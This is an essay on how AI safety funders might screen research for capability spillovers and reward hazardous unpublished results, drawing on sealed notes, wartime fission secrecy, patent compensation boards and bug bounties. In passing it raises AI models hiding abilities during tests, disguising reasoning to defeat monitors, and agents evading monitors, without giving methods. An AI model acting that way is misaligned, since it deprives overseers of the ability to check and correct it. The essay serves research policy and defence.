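Funders have mostly relied on short written exclusions instead of measurements. The Corrigibility Research Fund excludes work likely to notably speed up AI capabilities, and Harms is also moderately averse to research that a company such as Anthropic would be eager to hire someone to do. An outsider could judge whether companies want to hire for a kind of research more easily than its effect on AI progress, for example by looking at job advertisements. But AI companies also hire people to work on alignment, so applying this criterion strictly would exclude much of the research the fund wants.

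Benchmarks entered in the SafeBench contest "must clearly delineate safety and capabilities", according to *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*. An outside judge could partly check this by calculating a benchmark's correlation with capability across a few dozen models. Yet one of the top prizes went to Cybench, which measures hacking ability. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* lists the judges' criteria as the clarity of the safety assessment, the potential benefit of progress and the ease of evaluation. The award is defensible because nobody would mistake a high score on Cybench for a sign of safety rather than danger. But the requirement does not stop developers from training on the benchmark.

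The Center for AI Safety's stricter rule for its own research is harder for an outside judge to apply, because the judge would have to know why a method works.

*Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, suggests a more measurable approach for one kind of research. It offers up to $50,000 in computing credits and proposes training a model in defensive computer security, then measuring how much the training helps defenders and attackers. It warns that an apparent advantage for defenders may disappear when attackers work on the model, or may exist only because the model hides its abilities during tests. The announcement presents this as a research topic, but a funder could build an exclusion clause from it.

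An outside judge would need much more detail than most of these clauses give. A usable clause might disqualify any method that, when tested by an independent team, raises a named model's score on a hidden set of capability tests by more than two points or cuts the computation needed to reach a given score by more than 5%. The second condition matters because a method can make AI cheaper to build without raising any model's score.

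No such test exists for a theorem or a new way of describing a problem, so the funder has to rely on forecasts. Discussion seems to have improved agreement in the TASTE study, so the funder should ask at least two people to write separate forecasts of the spillover and then discuss them, rather than leave the decision to one manager.

### How much one training idea can matter

Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the recent growth in AI capabilities has come from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, also credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most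 important resource for AI research, because developers need it to find and test new methods.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, an idea that cuts the computation needed for a given result by 10% is worth about three weeks of progress, and one that halves it is worth nearly five months. These figures apply only to a developer who didn't already have the idea, and the savings from two ideas can't be added together if both eliminate the same computation. But unlike a chip, which helps only its owner, a published method can be used by everyone who reads the paper.

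AI companies guard such ideas closely. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A funder that pays academics to publish training methods may be giving AI developers the kind of information that companies keep from their competitors.

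Efficient training may also undermine plans to control AI by monitoring large computer clusters. In backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum user recalls a proposal that would let developers safely publish algorithmic advances because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If 10²⁶ operations can produce a leading model, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more operations. The worry is still reasonable because each published improvement lowers the computing power that inspectors would have to find.

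### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, examines the publication of AI research that people could misuse. Computer security researchers often favour disclosing a flaw, because the software's maker can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same will hold for AI. Publication does the most harm when attackers would not otherwise have found the information and can use it. It does the most good when it brings in more people to look for a remedy, a good remedy exists, and defenders can spread it quickly.

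Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that switches off a monitor used by five developers. The developers could block the phrase within days, so telling them helps a great deal, while telling anyone else before then adds little. Suppose instead that the researcher finds the monitor fails because models can learn to disguise their reasoning. This has no quick patch. Publishing the result might attract many researchers who could find a fix, but the weakness would also be exposed for longer.

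A capability advance fits this framework less well. The people who use it are mostly ordinary developers building better products, not attackers, and nobody can patch a more efficient training method. A funder has to ask whether the safety benefit will spread as fast as the capability. It might if the same training step produces both, but if developers can separate the two, they may adopt only the profitable part.

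### The most optimistic researcher decides

Several teams may hold the same result, and any of them can publish it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If each team acts on its own estimate of the consequences, the most optimistic team decides for everyone, and it has probably overestimated the benefits.

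Suppose publication would do one unit of net harm, and each of five researchers estimates its effect with an independent error whose standard deviation is one unit. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good, so the chance that at least one of them publishes is 58%. If the money and recognition from a prize persuade researchers to publish whenever they expect less than half a unit of harm, the chance rises to 84%.

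If the five voted and followed the majority, they would publish the harmful result 3% of the time. If publication did one unit of good instead, they would publish 97% of the time. If publication required everyone's consent, at least one person would block the good result 58% of the time. The vote works less well if all five rely on the same mistaken assumption. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that researchers share their reasons, or at least consider why others who could have published did not.

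A funder often knows several of the teams working on a question, so it could arrange such a vote in confidence. But competing teams may not want to reveal their findings, and a team that expects to lose the vote may publish first.

### The case against screening

The strictest screens may exclude the most useful safety work, because an AI system that does what people want is usually also a better product. A funder with a strict rule in 2017 might have refused to support research on human feedback and the work that built on it. Christiano argues that researchers learn more about a problem such as deception by building basic solutions and seeing how they fail. He also expects safety researchers to contribute only a small share of capability progress, since they are few and aren't trying to speed it up. That is a good argument about the average project, but a prize worth millions might attract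 people who are trying to advance capabilities.

Ren and colleagues suggest that charitable money should go to safety problems that persist or get worse as models become more capable, because developers will probably make progress on the others without a funder's help. This rule works well for factual accuracy, but less well for a fault that could cause serious harm before it disappears in a few years.

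Screening also rejects harmless work by mistake. Suppose 10 of every 100 safety results have a serious capability spillover, and a test catches 8 of them but also flags 18 of the 90 harmless ones. A funder that rejected all 26 flagged results would lose more than two harmless results for every harmful one it stopped. It would do better to use the test to choose which results need expert review, and to reject automatically only those with a large capability gain that an independent team has confirmed.

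Critics can also argue that leading developers already know most of what an outside researcher would discover, and Anthropic's redactions make this plausible. But a published method can still help developers who are further behind, and the leaders may have less time for safety work if their rivals catch up. A funder could ask the leading companies in confidence whether they already use a method, but it would have to describe the method first, and a company that had never heard of it could say yes and start using it.

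## Rewarding results that should stay secret

If a result is too dangerous to publish, its author loses most of the usual rewards for research. Nobody can cite the work, hiring committees cannot read it, and a rival who finds the same thing later may publish it and take the credit. A funder who wants to reward the author has to establish who had the result and when, find people to judge it without spreading it, and choose a reward that helps the author's career. Scientists have had a fairly good solution to the first problem since the eighteenth century, but the other two are harder.

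### Sealed notes and hashes

Since 1735 the French Academy of Sciences has let people deposit discoveries in sealed envelopes. According to the academy's *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), the purpose is to establish the date of a discovery with certainty without publishing it. The academy records the date on the envelope, in a register and on the author's receipt. The author can take the envelope back unopened or, after two years, ask a commission to open it. After a hundred years the academy may open it anyway.

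An article in Pour la Science (2013) by members of that commission describes how this has worked. In December 1846 the academy registered a sealed note from an American, Charles Jackson, on using ether as an anaesthetic. It opened the note the next month and later relied on it when awarding prizes to both Jackson and a rival claimant, William Morton. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin deposited a note on random motion in February 1940, while serving in the French army, and died a few months later. The academy opened it in 2000, and mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer sixty years after his death.

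A sealed note shows what its author claimed but not whether the claim was right. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays, which do not exist. He had deposited sealed notes before publishing four of his fourteen papers on them in the academy's journal. He never asked to have the notes opened, since nobody disputes priority for a false discovery. Charles Bertolus proposed tungsten filaments for light bulbs in a 1901 note, two years before a Hungarian company patented them, but he did not explain how to make a thin wire from such a brittle metal. A deposit also does not show that its author worked independently. Louis Pasteur wrote one on a silkworm disease six days after reading a rival team's paper.

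Today a researcher can prove, at almost no cost, that a file existed by a certain date while keeping its contents secret. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a short code, which for SHA-256 is 64 characters long. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The researcher can therefore publish the code now and the file in five years, and anyone can then recompute the code to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The date has to come from a source the researcher cannot alter, such as a newspaper or a public log that somebody else runs.

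People can sometimes guess a short secret from its hash. Suppose the result is a phrase that switches off a monitor, and there are a billion plausible phrases. A single graphics chip can hash them all in under a second and find the match. The researcher can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

A hash doesn't show who wrote the file, because someone who steals a draft can hash it too. It also doesn't show how many other hashes the same person has published. Someone who hashes all 32 possible sets of answers to five yes-or-no questions can later reveal only the correct set. The French academy limits this trick by accepting no more than two notes a year from each author. A funder could run a register, check depositors' identities, keep encrypted copies of their files, and publish how many unopened deposits each person has.

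### The fission papers

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to combine secrecy with credit. He feared that Germany would use nuclear fission research to build a bomb. He and his friends proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships send their papers to journals as usual, to establish priority, but ask the journals to delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

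The plan nearly worked, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British and American physicists were willing, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused because it doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement and feared that losing priority would make it harder to raise money for work on nuclear power. In April 1939 the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

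Szilard also realised that secrecy would hurt young researchers the most. He told the head of the US government's uranium committee that nobody should ask a physicist without a reputation to give up publishing for nothing, and suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries. The committee did almost nothing at the time.

In 1940 another physicist, Gregory Breit, persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a small committee, which decided by post what to hold back. The scheme was voluntary. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Smyth likewise hoped that the authors would receive "proper professional credit" after the war.

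The journal *Physical Review* received two papers on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941 and printed them in April 1946. Two of the authors, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. But nobody had planned how to end the secrecy. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) quotes letters in which the journal's editor asked the president of the American Physical Society about 18 withheld papers. The editor waited three weeks for an answer, then asked another physicist, who advised him to consult an official. The surviving letters don't show whether the editor did.

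The secret work on plutonium was unusually easy to reward, because everyone had already seen from the bomb why it mattered. An alignment researcher whose secret result helps prevent an accident may have no such proof of its importance.

The secrecy seems to have been worthwhile. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly kept the figure secret. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, but they could never get enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the voluntary system depended on authors noticing the danger. In June 1940 McMillan and Philip Abelson published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not connected it with fission.

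### Paying for wartime inventions

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took away patent rights in inventions useful only for atomic weapons or their materials, and offered compensation instead, which inventors applied for through a Patent Compensation Board. The law, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, bases these payments on factors including how useful, new and important the invention is, whether the federal government funded the research, and how much the government has used the invention.

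*For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) describes how Fermi and his Italian colleagues sought compensation for their patent on slowing down neutrons. They applied for $1.9m in 1948 and settled for $300,000 in 1953, which left each inventor about $28,000 after tax. The patent was public, but details of the government's use of it were secret, so they struggled to show what the patent was worth. An Atomic Energy Commission lawyer who opposed their claim acknowledged that applicants were largely "working in the dark".

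Other problems had nothing to do with the invention. Fermi sat on one of the commission's advisory committees, which the Justice Department decided was a conflict of interest. In 1950 another inventor, Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union, and the rest lost most of their bargaining power.

The Board handled few cases. *Incentives & Awards*, a US government review from about 1976, counts 38 in about thirty years, of which the Board had decided 29. The median case took three years and four months, and one was pending for 18 years. The review calls this reasonably quick by the standards of patent litigation, but concludes that the Board acted more like a substitute court than a body that encouraged invention. Its record is therefore better evidence about settling old claims than about motivating new research.

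Britain's Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors was much busier. A first commission, set up in 1919, had dealt with 1,794 cases and awarded about £1,334,000 by 1930, according to Hansard (1930). A second ran from 1946 to 1955 and sat in public for 397 days (The National Archives, *Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors (Cohen Commission)*). It could presumably hear so much in public because the war was over, but a jury could not do that with a result that is still dangerous.

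The Science Museum Group's *Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors* explains that inventors with patents had a right to negotiate payment, while those without relied on the Crown's generosity. Most alignment researchers would be in the second group. The commission could still be generous. It spent 44 days on radar claims in 1951 and made twenty awards totalling £93,100, including £50,000 to Robert Watson-Watt, according to the Science Museum Group's *Transcripts of hearings relating to radar claims*.

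Some deserving people will not ask for money. Papers Past's *Jet Inventor*, a May 1948 news report, says Frank Whittle had made no claim for his work on jet engines because he thought it wrong to profit from inventions he had developed as a serving officer. He received £100,000 without applying, according to Time's *Radar Man*. A restricted prize should therefore let colleagues who already know about a result nominate its author.

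### Credit that came too late

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a way for two people to agree on a key in public. GCHQ kept this work secret. American academics made the same discoveries independently and published them from 1976. Cocks's method is now known as RSA, after the initials of the three people who found it later.

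GCHQ disclosed its mathematicians' work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The American inventors later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, but Ellis, Cocks and Williamson never did. GCHQ's documents showed who was first, but by then others had spent twenty years turning the idea into a field of research and an industry.

Some delay was inevitable for a spy agency. But once the Americans had published, keeping secret who had found the methods first probably protected very little. A rule requiring deposits to be opened as soon as somebody else published the same result would have given Ellis credit while he was alive.

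### What secrecy cost other inventors

Secrecy also harms people who would have built on the work. During the Second World War the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, then lifted nearly all of those still in force on 30 November 1945. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate the effects of secrecy, comparing secret patents with others from the same year and technology.

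By this comparison, secret patents by inventors who did not work for the government's wartime research office were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later if they dated from 1945 rather than 1940. The difference appeared mainly in citations from inventions three or four years later and then faded. Gross concludes that long secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but did not make people forget the ideas permanently. Citations are an imperfect measure, because the Patent Office began printing them only in 1947 and its examiners probably added most of them.

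Inventors who received many secrecy orders in a field were also less likely to keep patenting in it, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government research contracts accounted for most of it. Secrecy seems to have delayed sales as well. Almost no new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, compared with about 10% of comparable terms from ordinary patents.

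The patent secrecy orders did keep secrets. New technical words from the secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945. A funder therefore has to weigh the security benefit of secrecy against the research lost to it.

Gross found no loss of citations for the government's own research contractors. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with people they trusted, which may have limited the harm from secrecy, although having a ready customer may also have helped. This is a reason for alignment funders to let approved researchers build on secret results.

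### Bug bounties

Software companies already pay for secret results on a large scale, through bug bounties. A researcher who finds a security flaw reports it privately, with instructions for reproducing it. The company confirms the flaw, pays according to how serious it is, and writes a fix. Under coordinated disclosure, both sides keep the flaw secret until users have had time to install the fix. The researcher can then publish the details and take the credit. AI developers run similar programmes, some of which cover ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

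A deadline stops the company from burying the report. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the company 90 days and then publishes the flaw even if no fix is ready. This gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly and lets the researcher know roughly when they will get credit.

Bounties can also attract floods of bad reports, as curl's maintainers found, but they handle secrecy well because the buyer can test a reported flaw and then fix it. They therefore suit a finding such as a phrase that disables a monitor, but not a more efficient training method or a weakness that can't be patched quickly.

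Word of a flaw can also leak during the waiting period. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word had leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

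The damage seems to have been smaller than people feared. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Still, a rumour about where to look is more useful to an attacker who can search with AI models. Anyone holding a dangerous result needs to decide in advance whom to warn and what to release if part of it leaks.

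### Secret alignment research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, tried secrecy without outside judges. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. He worried that some results might speed up AI capabilities. He also expected researchers to think more freely if they did not have to ask at every step whether an idea was safe to share.

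At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that this research had gone more slowly than it had hoped and that it was looking for other approaches. By early 2024 it had made policy and public communication its priorities. Outsiders cannot tell how much secrecy contributed to the slow progress. The problem may have been too hard, or outside critics might have spotted a dead end sooner if the work had been public. Secrecy also meant that donors had to rely largely on MIRI's own judgement, and that researchers who left would have had little to show a new employer.

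Outside judges can take unpublished evidence into account. On 20 October 2026, the evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that do not appear in the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

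The public therefore learned METR's conclusion without seeing the examples behind it. Prize judges would similarly have to announce their decisions without showing the evidence, and readers would have to decide whether to trust them. METR's verdict is easier to trust because it was partly unfavourable. Judges who announce only winners have fewer chances to show their independence, so they should also publish how many entries they rejected and, in general terms, why.

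### How a restricted prize could work

Suppose a researcher discovers how AI agents can evade a common type of monitor, and a fund offers $100,000 for important results that are too dangerous to publish.

| Step | What happens | Who learns the method |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The author publishes a hash and leaves an encrypted copy with the fund | Nobody new |
| First check | Judges read a summary that omits the method | Nobody new |
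| Judging | Three judges study the full result, and two other researchers try to reproduce it | Five people |
| Payment | The fund pays $25,000 when the judges approve the result and $75,000 when the others reproduce it | Nobody new |
| Citation | The fund announces the winner and the general subject | Nobody new |
| Review | After two years, two new judges decide whether to publish | Two more people |

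The judges would first decide whether the result is hazardous, and they would face the same difficulties as in screening for capability spillovers. If the monitor is already in use, the fund should tell the monitor's developers about the flaw before the judges discuss prizes.

Before clearing a judge, the fund would check the person's employer, investments and research plans, and agree with them on penalties for a leak. If the result is a capability advance, the fund should exclude anyone who works for an AI developer, because a judge cannot forget a useful training method. This might rule out some of the best-qualified people. Judges and replicators should work on computers without an internet connection, and the replicators should use a small model if it is enough to test the claim.

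Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. If each reader independently has a 1% chance a year of leaking the result, the chance of at least one leak in two years is about 10% with five readers and 33% with twenty. So a fund can't rely on wide review to catch mistakes, as an ordinary journal can.

A cheque alone would not do much for a young researcher who has spent two years on work that no employer can read. The fund could add a fellowship that pays a salary for the next project, much as Szilard suggested. Judges could also write confidential references that describe the difficulty and quality of the work without describing the method. A hiring committee would have to trust these references, but committees already do that when they cannot follow a candidate's research.

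The public citation might read, "for a result on monitoring AI agents, which three judges found important and a second team reproduced." The citation's value, like a public medal's, would depend on the judges' reputation. Even this description could give rivals a useful hint, so for the most sensitive results, the fund could name only "AI safety" as the subject and announce all of a year's winners together.

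At the two-year review, the fund should publish the result unless the judges give specific reasons to wait and set another date. Without this default, the judges will usually choose to wait. Gross describes how wartime officials tended to leave secrecy orders in place to be safe. If somebody else publishes the result before the review, the fund should open the deposit and confirm the original author's date. Unlike the French academy, the fund should not let authors withdraw deposits that turn out to be wrong, because later judges need to see the mistakes too.

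### Favouritism, false claims and weak work

In a small field, the people qualified to judge a secret result will often know its author. In *A Wrack Behind*, Kings Norton calls Whittle a friend and recalls that in 1947 an official asked him to appraise Whittle's work on the jet engine for the Royal Commission. Hardly anyone would dispute that Whittle deserved an award, but outsiders could judge the jet engine for themselves, which they could not do with a secret method for evading monitors.

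Access to the judges can also be unfair. According to Hansard (1955), the Royal Commission considered only claims that government departments referred to it, so the departments that had used inventions also controlled access to the hearing. A prize fund should accept deposits directly from authors. It could draw judges by lot from a cleared pool, exclude the author's colleagues and recent collaborators, and have a second panel re-examine a random tenth of the decisions. When a result becomes public, the fund should publish the judges' written reasons, so the judges know someone will eventually check their work.

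Setting the size of the prize in advance would also help. Kremer expects lobbying and underpayment when officials set the price of a finished invention, and secrecy makes both easier to hide.

Secrecy also attracts claims that are hard to disprove. A court decision on Justia concerns a man who claimed compensation for being the first to give the United States the formulas for the hydrogen bomb. In 1956 the court sent the case back to the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Patent Compensation Board heard the claim again in full. A restricted prize should pay only for something that cleared researchers can reproduce, or for a proof that a computer can check. If an author objects that even a test would be too dangerous, the fund could look for a harmless version of the experiment. If there isn't one, it should not pay the prize.

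The hardest problem may be that secrecy protects weak work from critics. Suppose a weak paper has a 5% chance of winning a public $100,000 prize, because readers usually find the flaw, but a 20% chance of getting past three judges working in secret. If a secret prize of the same size paid everything at once, the author could expect $20,000 from it, compared with $5,000 from the public one.

Delaying most of the money until another team reproduces the result removes most of that advantage. If the fund pays $25,000 on approval and $75,000 after replication, a weak result with a 20% chance of approval and then a 10% chance of replication would earn $6,500 on average. A sound result with an 80% chance of approval and then a 90% chance of replication would still earn $74,000. These figures assume that the fund pays replicators the same whatever they find.

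Authors should not be able to choose the secret prize just because fewer people would read their work. If the judges decide that a result is safe to publish, the fund should return it and let the author enter it for a public prize of the same size.
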